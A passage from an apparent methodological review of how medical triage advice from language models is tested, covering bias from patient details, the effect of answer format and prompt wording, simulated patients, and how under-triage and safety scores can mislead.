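In clear cases the remark had no significant effect, and the under-triage rate was slightly lower with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that strong clinical signs protect these cases from outside influence. Another explanation is that a remark can have little effect on a case the model almost always gets wrong or almost always gets right. Of the 35 under-triage errors in this analysis, 28 came from the asthma scenario, which the model got wrong nearly every time with or without a remark. The other six scenarios had seven such errors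 between them, and three had none. The test also did not count shifts towards more urgent care and left out every patient at levels A and B, so it cannot show that clear cases in general resist such remarks.

The results for race and gender are too imprecise to show equal treatment. The model under-triaged the patient in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about White patients. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with Black patients having half the odds of under-triage that White patients have, or more than seven times those odds. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the interval reflects "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". This reading is correct, but it is hard to reconcile with a passage they quote from their revised discussion, which credits ChatGPT Health with "resistance to sociodemographic biases".

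OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature before it answers, reacted differently to the same 960 prompts. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that the friend's remark made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.08, interval 0.62 to 1.88). The tool under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies and over-triaged in 68.0% of those about patients who could stay at home. Susceptibility to a friend's opinion therefore varies by product, and testers have to measure it for each one.

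### Laboratory data and the crisis banner

Ramaswamy and colleagues did not treat test results and other findings as a fifth factor. A blood test can change the correct answer, but a patient's race or a friend's remark should not.

Adding the findings reduced over-triage of patients who could stay at home and raised accuracy at level C from 67.5% to 86.2%. Of the two emergencies, asthma was under-triaged slightly less often and ketoacidosis more often. In one ketoacidosis reply, the model wrote, "Your potassium and creatinine are currently okay, which is reassuring". It may have given too much weight to a few normal values and too little to the abnormal ones, though five failures are weak evidence for this. In contrast, Jia and colleagues found that the same data cut OpenEvidence's under-triage of emergencies from 25% to zero. OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level for 65 prompts, none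 of which included test results.

This comparison also changed several things at once. The fuller version added vital signs, examination findings, laboratory results and a sentence telling the model that the results had just appeared on the patient's online portal, so the totals do not show which addition helped.

The study's most disturbing result concerned a banner that ChatGPT displays below some replies, with a link to the American suicide and crisis line. In the main test, one scenario described a patient with suicidal thoughts who had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Taken alone, this pair suggests that the normal results stopped the banner from appearing.

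A reviewer asked for more vignettes, and the team tested seven scenarios in all, with 224 responses.

| Suicidal thoughts, as the study classifies them | Banner with test results | Banner without |
|---|---|---|
| Active, method in mind (main-test scenario) | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Active, method in mind (new parent) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Active, method in mind (acute stress) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
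| Active, no method (job loss) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Active, no method (antidepressant failure) | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Active, no method (alcohol) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Passive | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The first explanation had to be rejected because the banner appeared more often with test results in the antidepressant scenario and never appeared in four scenarios. A matched pair shows how a change affected one patient, but finding out whether the effect is general requires testing more patients.

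Ramaswamy and colleagues described the banner as inverted relative to risk because it appeared more often for patients without a method in mind (25 of 128 responses, 20%) than for those with one (16 of 96, 17%). However, nearly all the banners in each group came from a single scenario. Their reply to the reviewers also counts the alcohol scenario among those with a method, but the supplementary table does not. There is strong evidence that the banner is erratic, which is a serious enough fault in a suicide safeguard, but not that it systematically favours lower-risk patients.

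### Changes that are not what they seem

A factorial comparison can mislead if the tester changes more than the intended feature. In the ChatGPT Health prompts, a Black patient is "a 45-year-old Black man" and a White patient is "a 45-year-old man", so the study compares prompts that state the patient's race with prompts that omit it. If the advice had differed, the cause might have been either the patient being Black or the mention of race itself. The two effects could also have cancelled out, for example if any mention of race made the model more cautious and the word "Black" made it less so.

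Leaving race out of the White patient's version is defensible, since White users may rarely mention their race when they ask about a sore throat. But a tester who wants to know the effect of being Black should state the patient's race in both versions, as Ito and colleagues did for GPT-4. Adding a third version with no race would separate the effect of mentioning race from the effect of the race mentioned. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for indirect details about a patient. It adds each of 32 details to emergency records in both a positive and a negative wording, so every version contains an extra detail.

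A more basic difficulty is that some features do change a patient's medical risk. If the 22-year-old with suspected appendicitis is a woman, the cause of the pain could be a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal within hours. Unless the vignette rules this out, more urgent advice is appropriate for her than for a man, and a test that counts every difference as bias would penalise a system for giving it.

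A barrier to care can also be a good reason to change the advice. If a patient can't get to a clinic or afford one, the emergency department may be the only safe choice. Before running a test that changes one feature, the tester should write down for each vignette whether that feature should affect the advice and in which direction.

### Swapping gender in hospital cases

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) audited gender bias on a much larger scale. They built 9,368 original vignettes from the records of a Boston emergency department, keeping each patient's real age, vital signs, complaint and medications. Because the records contain no names, they added a first name typical of the patient's race and gender. They then created 9,346 pairs by copying vignettes with the opposite gender and a matching name, leaving out 22 cases, such as pregnancy complaints and prostate problems, where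 the swap would have made no sense.

Five models, none of them among the strongest current ones, assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index. Young and Matthews measured the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two patients received different levels. They also calculated the ratio between flips in which the woman got the less urgent level and flips in which the man did. A ratio of 1 means that both were equally common.

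The researchers decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would exceed random variation, and all five models had higher rates than that. But they also ran a "blind" condition, which removed the name, age and gender and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Nothing else differed between the two patients in a pair, so their blind versions should be identical texts, and flips between them are a rough measure of noise.

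| Model | Flips with gender and name swapped | Flips in the blind condition | Ratio of women to men given the less urgent level, after the swap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) |
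| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) |

Nemotron changed its answer 43.8% of the time after the swap, but it did so even more often when the patients were indistinguishable, so most of its flips are probably noise. This comparison is an imperfect measure of noise, because a model may be less stable when it does not know the patient's age, and Young and Matthews repeated identical full prompts only with Gemini. In that test, Gemini flipped 0.4% of the time on 500 vignettes, so the swap clearly caused most of its flips.

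DeepSeek's flip rate is no higher than its noise, but its flips show the clearest bias. Noise should give women and men the less urgent level equally often, but DeepSeek gave it to the woman in about 8% of all pairs and to the man in about 4%, a ratio of 2.15. Counting only flips would have ranked DeepSeek with Mistral, whose flips did not clearly favour either sex.

Someone comparing only group averages could also have missed the problem. DeepSeek placed women and men in the two most urgent levels at rates 2.4 percentage points apart, well within the 5 points that Young and Matthews had set as acceptable.

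The main comparison changed both the name and the gender, so another comparison changed only the gender for two models. DeepSeek still favoured men, with a ratio of 1.57. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.00, so its preference appeared only when the name changed as well, and a test that changed only the gender would have missed it.

Telling the models to ignore demographics did little to reduce DeepSeek's ratio, which was still 2.12. Removing the name, age and gender brought it to 1.00, as expected when the two texts are identical, but DeepSeek then agreed less with the triage levels nurses had assigned. Age matters in triage, so hiding it from a model makes its triage worse.

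Excluding 22 cases did not remove every legitimate difference between the sexes. The sample still included abdominal pain and chest pain, whose likely causes differ between women and men. For abdominal pain, this difference would often justify more urgent care for the woman, but DeepSeek tended to do the opposite. For chest pain, it can justify more urgent care for the man, since men have heart attacks at younger ages. A gender ratio calculated over all complaints combines these cases with others, such as an injured wrist, in which gender should hardly matter.

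### One stigmatising detail

*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (Jarrett and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2026) used what later happened to real patients to determine the right answer. It paired patients from emergency department records at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The two patients in each pair had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one later deteriorated. Three open models had to choose which of the two should get priority. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

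The researchers then added a detail to the record of the patient who would get worse and counted how often the model switched its choice to the other patient. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

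Those percentages are the worst results among several models and hospitals, and they count only switches away from the sicker patient. Any added sentence might cause some switches through noise alone. Comparing stigmatising with neutral wording is a better test because both versions contain an added detail. Stigmatising wording caused more of these harmful switches than neutral wording in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

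However, the two wordings sometimes describe different patients. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". Someone who injected heroin today has a higher risk of overdose and serious infection than someone stable on treatment, so the second wording changes the medical facts as well as the tone. If anything, the higher risk is a reason to see the patient sooner, which makes a drop in priority harder to defend. But the pair can't show how much of the effect comes from stigma. To test that, both versions would have to report heroin use today, one in neutral terms and the other in the words of a frustrated clinician.

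## How the wording and format of the test change the result

Matched vignettes change the patient but not the prompt. A tester can also describe the same patient differently or require a different form of answer. If this changes the advice, the score reflects the test as well as the model.

### What the ChatGPT Health prompt required

Each prompt in the ChatGPT Health test was a first-person message, with the patient's details under headings such as "About me" and "My situation". The model had to use only the information in the message and reply with an explanation of up to 150 words, one letter from A to D, and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The last line was an instruction to pick a letter even if the model would normally ask clarifying questions. This is a forced-choice format, in which the model has to choose one triage level from a fixed list.

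A reviewer suggested letting the model answer freely and sorting the answers into levels afterwards. In the study's *Peer Review File*, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a single-letter answer can be scored reproducibly, without interpreting prose. They also said they had tried no other prompt. They used one template, with or without test results, for all 960 responses. This protects them from the suspicion that they adjusted the prompt until the model failed, but it leaves the study with no evidence on how much its results depend on the prompt. They acknowledged that requiring a letter may hide the hedged advice a model would otherwise give.

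OpenAI also objected to the format. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. DHInsights reports that the Mount Sinai researchers accepted that point but repeated their argument that clearly written vignettes make the test conservative. The study had not tested such conversations, so both sides were predicting the results.

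### Five models and 17 new scenarios

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested other formats in a reply that first appeared in March 2026. They gave five models 17 scenarios covering the same four triage levels, using two formats. The exam format kept the original study's constraints. The other format was a patient-style message with no instructions about how to answer, and two AI judges converted the models' replies into triage levels. The researchers also ran the asthma scenario 25 times per model in each of two versions that differed only in whether the model had to answer with a letter.

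| Model | All scenarios, exam format | All scenarios, patient-style | Asthma, forced letter | Asthma, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
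| All five | 63.6% | 70.1% | | |

In the asthma scenario, three models recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words, but in at most 24% of responses when they had to choose a letter. The other constraints seemed to matter much less. GPT-5.2 stayed at 5 correct out of 10 on the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios when the ban on outside information, the ban on questions or the word limit was added, but got all 10 right when it answered in free text.

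These figures have several limitations. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction, and some of the patients differed greatly from the originals. The new ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, with fruity-smelling breath, so the models' perfect score on that case is weak evidence of how they would handle the milder original. The patient-style condition also removed the answer format and a system prompt (instructions that the user does not see) at the same time. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in their region.

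Requiring the models to answer with a letter also did not cause the failure on its own. When the asthma patient wrote a very short message, all five models chose the letter for emergency care in every response.

The results on the original prompts were also mixed, and an effect found with one description of an asthma attack did not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 failed 21 of 25 times on the new asthma scenario when it had to answer with a letter, but it sent the original asthma patient to hospital in all 16 versions of the vignette without test results. Claude Opus made no errors on the new scenario but chose the emergency department in only 7 of the 16 original versions. Removing the constraints made GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash less likely to send the original asthma patient to hospital, while Claude Opus became slightly more cautious about ketoacidosis.

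The reassuring or alarming remark in the original ketoacidosis prompts also strongly affected Claude Opus's recommendations. The model recommended the emergency department in all eight versions without the remark, but in only one of the eight with it. The protection that Ramaswamy and colleagues attributed to strong clinical signs evidently does not extend to every model.

### The original cases in four formats

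In a later version of the reply, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a much better experiment. They gave six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, two Claude models and two Gemini models) one version of each of the 60 original vignettes in four formats. A language model rewrote the cases in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
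|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, accuracy was lowest when patient-style messages allowed free-text answers and highest when the same messages required a multiple-choice letter. The researchers changed their conclusion. In the title of the March version, they blamed the format and "not model capability", but in the new title they wrote "not only model capability". They also now reject the general claim that natural interaction improves triage.

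The 50% under-triage rate is less alarming when read alongside the models' replies. The judges scored all the under-triaged answers as "24 to 48 hours", but the models had typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. Because the scale has no level for "today", they chose the nearest less urgent one.

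By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked a direct question. A model that must answer with a letter can do neither. Even with free text, the judge still has to assign the plan a single triage level before the patient has answered.

The models may have given different advice in the two formats. They wrote a new response for each format, so the difference between 50% and 20.8% combines any change in the advice with the change in scoring, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. A tester could learn more by asking for advice in prose and then, in the same conversation, asking the model which letter best matches that advice.

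The format does not explain every result. Models did badly in all four formats on the asthma patient without test results. By the first judge's labels, they chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 responses to the exact prompt and in none of 12 after the rewrite. This may be partly because the case's triage label is debatable. On the asthma case with test results, the six models sent the patient to hospital in all 12 responses to the exact prompt, whereas ChatGPT Health had failed in 13 of 16. Jia and colleagues also found far less under-triage when they put the original prompts to OpenEvidence. The format alone cannot account for these differences between products, because the prompts were the same.

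The comparison with ChatGPT Health is still rough, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%), compared with 52% across all 16 versions. Its only correct answer to the asthma vignette without test results happened to be on the version they used.

Instructions can also change which model scores highest. In another test, with one run per case, the researchers added a long instruction telling the model to act as an experienced clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant had been the least accurate of the six models in free text, at 74.2%, but with this instruction it had the highest score, 90.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%, the lowest score. Part of the change may come from scoring, since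 the instruction also required a fixed set of answers, but a ranking based on one prompt is still of little use.

### Where the letter goes wrong

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up led by Fraile Navarro, tested for the format effect in open-weight models, whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. Multiple choice lowered the smallest model's accuracy but raised that of two larger models. Changing which letter stood for which triage level brought the smallest model's accuracy back to what it was with free text. This suggests that the model was biased toward particular letters and had not misread the cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that the models' internal signals for medical content were active while the models read the case in both formats, but inactive when they produced the letter.

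Testers can easily check whether the answer format affects the score by shuffling which letter labels each triage level. If the model tends to pick the same letter rather than the same level, the score partly reflects how the answers were listed.

Format made less difference in psychiatric triage. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 vignettes. Accuracy was 53.2% when the prompt defined four levels and required the chatbot to choose one, and 58.9% when it asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included timing, which an AI judge then converted into a level. The chatbots recognised 94% of emergencies in the first format and 96% in the second. Asking for timing probably helped, since it gave the judge something definite to convert. Two people who coded a sample of the recommendations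 agreed with the judge 82% of the time and with each other 83% of the time. The judge was about as reliable as another person, but that much disagreement over the coding makes the gap of about six points between formats hard to interpret.

### When the decisive fact comes late

In an emergency department, facts emerge one by one in conversation, and the decisive one may come last. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, by Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), examined how six models use facts that come up later. It used 425 nurse–patient conversations generated by language models from emergency department records, and 50 written by clinicians.

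The models assigned an Emergency Severity Index level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining conversation. Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with the correct levels using a weighted kappa, which penalises confusing level 1 with level 5 more than with level 2. Kappa was between 0.59 and 0.70 when the models received the complete written record. It was lower at every stage of the conversations and did not improve significantly as the models received more of the conversation.

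To find out which turns the models relied on, the researchers altered the conversations.

- Deleting the opening four turns changed kappa by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first stage, and the effect persisted at later stages.
- Deleting turns from later in the conversation changed almost nothing.
- Moving the opening to the end brought scores back to their usual level once the model had read it.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, a word that usually means giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But the complaint kept its influence even at the end of the conversation, so the models seem to depend on the complaint itself, wherever it appears. Order still had some effect, because shuffling the turns also changed the scores.

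The models could identify the facts given later in the conversation but did not use them well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they listed more for sicker patients. But in the four open-weight models, the probability assigned to the correct triage level typically fell by a factor of two to six from the opening to the end of the conversation.

Three clinicians read 50 of the generated conversations and could decide at any stage or wait for more. They tended to wait for later turns than the models did, and each reached a kappa above 0.88, so the necessary facts were in the text. The best model, given the same choice, reached 0.295. However, the models had to answer with a single number, and the main runs had extended reasoning switched off. Switching it on did not help the larger models, but given the free-text results, it would be worth letting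 them answer in prose as well.

A tester can check whether the order of symptoms changes the advice by writing two versions of an ordinary vignette. One opens with two weeks of tiredness and mentions black, tarry stools only in its last sentence. The other opens with the stools and ends with the tiredness. Both describe the same patient, so any consistent difference in the advice comes from the order.

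### Simulated patients

Studying a real conversation requires someone to answer the model's questions. Researchers increasingly give this job to another language model, which plays the patient.

Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, built a patient simulator from the records of 519 real medical visits. They turned each visit into a vignette and gave it to a language model with instructions for playing the patient. The simulated patient opens with a brief complaint, uses everyday words such as "runny nose", and mentions one or two symptoms at a time. It gives details such as severity and duration only if the program being tested asks for them, so a test can penalise a program that fails to ask an important question.

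Two clinicians then read the conversations, and both judged the simulated patient's answers consistent in 97.7% of cases. This is a good check that the simulator kept to its vignette, but it is not evidence that real patients talk this way.

Like the simulator in Heerschap and colleagues' test, this one also denies any symptom that the vignette does not mention. The clinicians' check could not detect this flaw, because the denial is consistent with the vignette even if the real patient had the symptom and nobody wrote it down. The instructions also forbid the simulated patient to say that information is missing.

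*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, by Auger and Scott (2026), avoids most such gaps by inventing the facts first. For each of 33 headache and facial pain diagnoses, a program chose symptoms that met the official diagnostic criteria and filled in the other details at random. It also gave each patient a way of talking, based on seven traits, including talkativeness, knowledge of health and command of English. A scripted doctor asked standard questions, and a language model wrote the patient's answers from the chosen facts. The models under test then read the transcript.

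Because the researchers controlled every fact, they could also vary how many each transcript included, from 40 clinical features in the complete transcripts to eight in the shortest. They counted a response as unsafe if it recommended routine follow-up or self-management for an emergency, such as bleeding around the brain. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice for 7.0% of emergencies with complete transcripts and 42.9% with the shortest. For GPT-5 mini, the model named in the ChatGPT Health study log, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

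These results count against the assumption that a vague message makes a model more cautious. But the reference standard was based on all the patient's facts, including those left out of the transcript. If a transcript does not mention that the headache began suddenly, nothing in it may distinguish a brain haemorrhage from a migraine. A comparison with clinicians reading the same eight answers would show how much of the increase a careful reader could have avoided. The triage question also offered only four levels of follow-up, with no option to ask for more information. For decisions about scans and other tests, the models could answer that they had too little information, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 13.8% of decisions with the shortest transcripts.

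Auger and Scott's simulator did not let the tested models ask questions, so it measured how they cope with missing facts, not whether they would have found them by asking. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests in which the model can ask questions and receive answers that the tester has written in advance. This would avoid the improvisation of a simulated patient, but no script can anticipate every question, so the tester would also have to choose a default answer for the rest. "I don't know" is probably a better default than "no".

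Repeating a test on conversations written by people also helps. Srirag and colleagues found that later turns brought no significant improvement in either generated or clinician-written conversations, so the simulator is unlikely to have caused the result.

### Repeated runs and different writers

Language models can give different answers to the same message because they choose their words partly at random. How much the answers vary depends on the model and its settings. Ito and colleagues found that GPT-4's advice sometimes changed between identical runs, but Weilnhammer and colleagues sent each message to newer models three times and found an intraclass correlation of 0.971. A value of 1 would mean that the advice varied only between cases, never between runs of the same case. However, they had set the models' randomness low, which people using a consumer chatbot usually cannot do.

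Consistent answers to one wording can give false confidence. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment tested Claude Opus on an asthma case in an exam format. The model chose emergency care in five of five runs with the structured wording, none of five with a realistic patient message, and five of five with a very short patient message. The two patient messages shared a system prompt, but the structured version had a different one. A tester who had used only the realistic message would have concluded that the model always fails. When the number of responses is fixed, testing several versions of the message is therefore better than running one version many times.

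The ChatGPT Health study ran each of its 960 prompts once, so when one version of a vignette produced different advice from the other 15, there was no way to tell whether the patient's features or chance caused the difference. A reviewer also pointed out that most of the variations hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate stress tests.

Results also vary with the person or program that writes the message. For the experiment with four formats, the researchers told a language model to rewrite the 60 vignettes without changing any facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found eight that had changed the content or the urgency, which the researchers replaced. Four of these had softened warning signs, and two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results. Without that check, the researchers would have faulted the models for missing urgency that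 the rewriting had removed.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the writer mattered much less. When GPT-5.4 wrote the patients' messages instead of Claude Opus 4.6, average accuracy changed by only 0.8 percentage points, and models did not do noticeably better on messages written by their own maker's model. But the researchers required the messages to contain every fact needed for triage, and the median message from Claude Opus was 564 words long, so changing the writer tested differences in style.

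People who type in their own symptoms also choose which facts to mention. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial in which a model's accuracy dropped sharply when real users supplied the information, partly because they left things out. A tester can measure this variation by showing several people the same patient's story, asking each to write to the model in their own words, and comparing the advice they receive.

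## Scoring the answers and counting the evidence

A vignette test compares the triage levels a model recommended with the levels that count as correct. The tester has to summarize this comparison in a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can make the same model look safe or dangerous. The tester also has to work out how many separate pieces of evidence the responses provide, which is often far fewer than the number of responses.

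### Equal accuracy, unequal danger

Suppose that two models each triage the same 30 patients, ten at each of three levels. The results below are invented.

| Correct level | Cautious model's advice | Relaxed model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 5 self-care, 5 doctor | 10 self-care |
| Doctor | 9 doctor, 1 emergency | 1 self-care, 9 doctor |
| Emergency | 10 emergency | 5 doctor, 5 emergency |

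Statisticians call this kind of table a confusion matrix. Both models are right about 24 patients, an accuracy of 80%. But the cautious model's six mistakes all send people to more care than they need, while the relaxed model keeps five of the ten emergency patients away from the hospital.

Other measures show the difference. In the formulas, *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of patients whose correct level is *i* and who were advised level *j*, where a higher level is more urgent. *N* is the total number of patients, and *n*ᵢ is the number whose correct level is *i*.

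| Measure | Formula | Cautious | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Σ *n*ᵢᵢ / *N* | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy at one level (here, self-care) | *n*ᵢᵢ / *n*ᵢ | 50% | 100% |
| Sensitivity for emergencies | *n*ᵢᵢ / *n*ᵢ at the top level | 100% | 50% |
| Under-triage rate | Σ *n*ᵢⱼ with *j* < *i*, / *N* | 0% | 20% |
| Over-triage rate | Σ *n*ᵢⱼ with *j* > *i*, / *N* | 20% | 0% |
| Safety of advice | Σ *n*ᵢⱼ with *j* ≥ *i*, / *N* | 100% | 80% |
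| Mean cost per patient | Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*n*ᵢⱼ / *N* | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The last row needs a cost *c*ᵢⱼ for each kind of mistake. Here every under-triage error costs 5 and every over-triage error costs 1.

*symptomcheckR*, a free software package for analysing these tests, calculates several of the measures. Its "safety of advice" is 100% minus the under-triage rate, so reporting both adds no information. The package also calculates the inclination to over-triage, the share of a program's errors that are over-triage. This share doesn't measure how many errors the program made, so a program whose only error is an over-triage scores 100%, the same as one that sends everybody to hospital.

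### One product, several error rates

Under-triage rates also depend on which patients are included in the denominator. ChatGPT Health's widely reported 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses about clear emergencies. The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also give 43 errors in 480 responses to all clear cases, or 9%. Adding the edge cases makes it 46 in 960, or 5%. All three rates are correct. The last two are lower because they include patients whom nobody could under-triage and many others for whom the study accepted two triage levels. Accuracy also changes, from 66% for the clear cases to 81% for all cases.

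Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, rescored ChatGPT Health on 78 vignettes from the same study, including the textbook emergencies, and compared it with four small open models. They left out the versions with a remark, a barrier to care or a stated race. ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 84.6%, and it under-triaged 4 of the 78 vignettes (5.1%). Those two figures alone don't show that the product almost always told one patient with asthma to wait.

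A program that told every patient to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" would be 62% accurate, because that is the correct answer or one of two accepted answers for 48 of the 78 vignettes. It would score higher than Mistral 7B (59%) and DeepSeek-R1 7B (50%), although it would never send an emergency to hospital.

Marimuthu and colleagues also had a language model judge the explanations, and it flagged invented clinical details in 69% of those from ChatGPT Health. It is hard to treat this figure as a rate of fabrication, because the judge had to flag any clinical content that was not in the patient's message, including reasonable inferences. One of their two published examples of fabrication comes from Mistral 7B, which suggested postpartum depression in a man caring for a six-week-old baby. They call this biologically impossible, but fathers do become depressed after a birth, and the original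 study's case list gives the new parent's diagnosis as "postpartum mood disorder".

### Six models, all "100% safe"

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 synthetic patients with fever. A program generated the cases from summary statistics of 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, Nigeria. The correct answer was "refer now" (within an hour) for 100 patients, "refer today" for 60 and "treat here" for 40. One author set these answers without a panel of physicians.

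The safety score was the share of "refer now" patients for whom the model did *not* answer "treat here". Every model scored 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 96.4% to 100%.

Accuracy varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right in 67.5% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 59.5%, Llama 3.3 70B in 43.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 39.0%. Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B scored only 1.0% and 0.5%, because almost none of their replies contained any of the three phrases that the scoring program looked for. Replies the program couldn't read still counted as safe because they were not "treat here", so 200 blank replies would also have scored 100% for safety.

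Gabriel and colleagues checked 20 of the unreadable replies from each model and found sensible clinical reasoning in them. The limit of 150 tokens per reply (a little over 100 words) probably caused much of the problem, since both models tend to reason at length before they answer. The unreadable replies don't show what the models would have advised, so they are not evidence of either safety or danger.

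A program that always answered "refer now" would also have scored 100% for safety. Its accuracy would have been 50%, higher than Llama 3.3 70B's or Llama 3.1 8B's, although both models gave readable answers. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores may partly reflect a tendency to escalate, and that their score does not count over-referral.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) left unreadable replies out of the calculation. This did little harm there, because at most 2.7% of any model's replies were unreadable, but the same method would have left almost none of Qwen's replies to score. A better rule is to report the share of readable replies separately and to count a case as safe only if the model gave safe advice. If a model fails to answer in the required form, the tester should also raise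 the word limit and run it again before drawing conclusions about its medical judgement.

In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on the same 200 cases and added a stricter measure, the share of "refer now" patients for whom the model answered "refer now". The error counts in the table were calculated from their published percentages.

| | Accuracy | Original safety score | Strict sensitivity | Safety of advice | Under-triage errors | Over-triage errors |
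|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 4 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 21 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 100% | 23% | 47% | 106 | 2 |
| Always "refer now" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 100%, 47% or 23% for safety, depending on the measure. It answered "refer today" for 77 of the 100 patients who needed to leave within the hour, including some with meningitis or cerebral malaria. Llama 3.3 70B would have kept 21 of the 60 "refer today" patients at the health centre, a different kind of error that neither emergency measure covers.

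Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 43% in the first version of the benchmark to 68% in the second, on the same cases. The prompt, the word limit and the program that read the replies had all changed, so the cause is unclear. The 25-point rise is as large as the gap between the best and third-best models in the first version.

### What an error costs

A cost-weighted score combines both kinds of error in one number. Gabriel and Olawuyi set these costs for a typical Nigerian health centre:

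| Correct level | Model says "treat here" | Model says "refer today" | Model says "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

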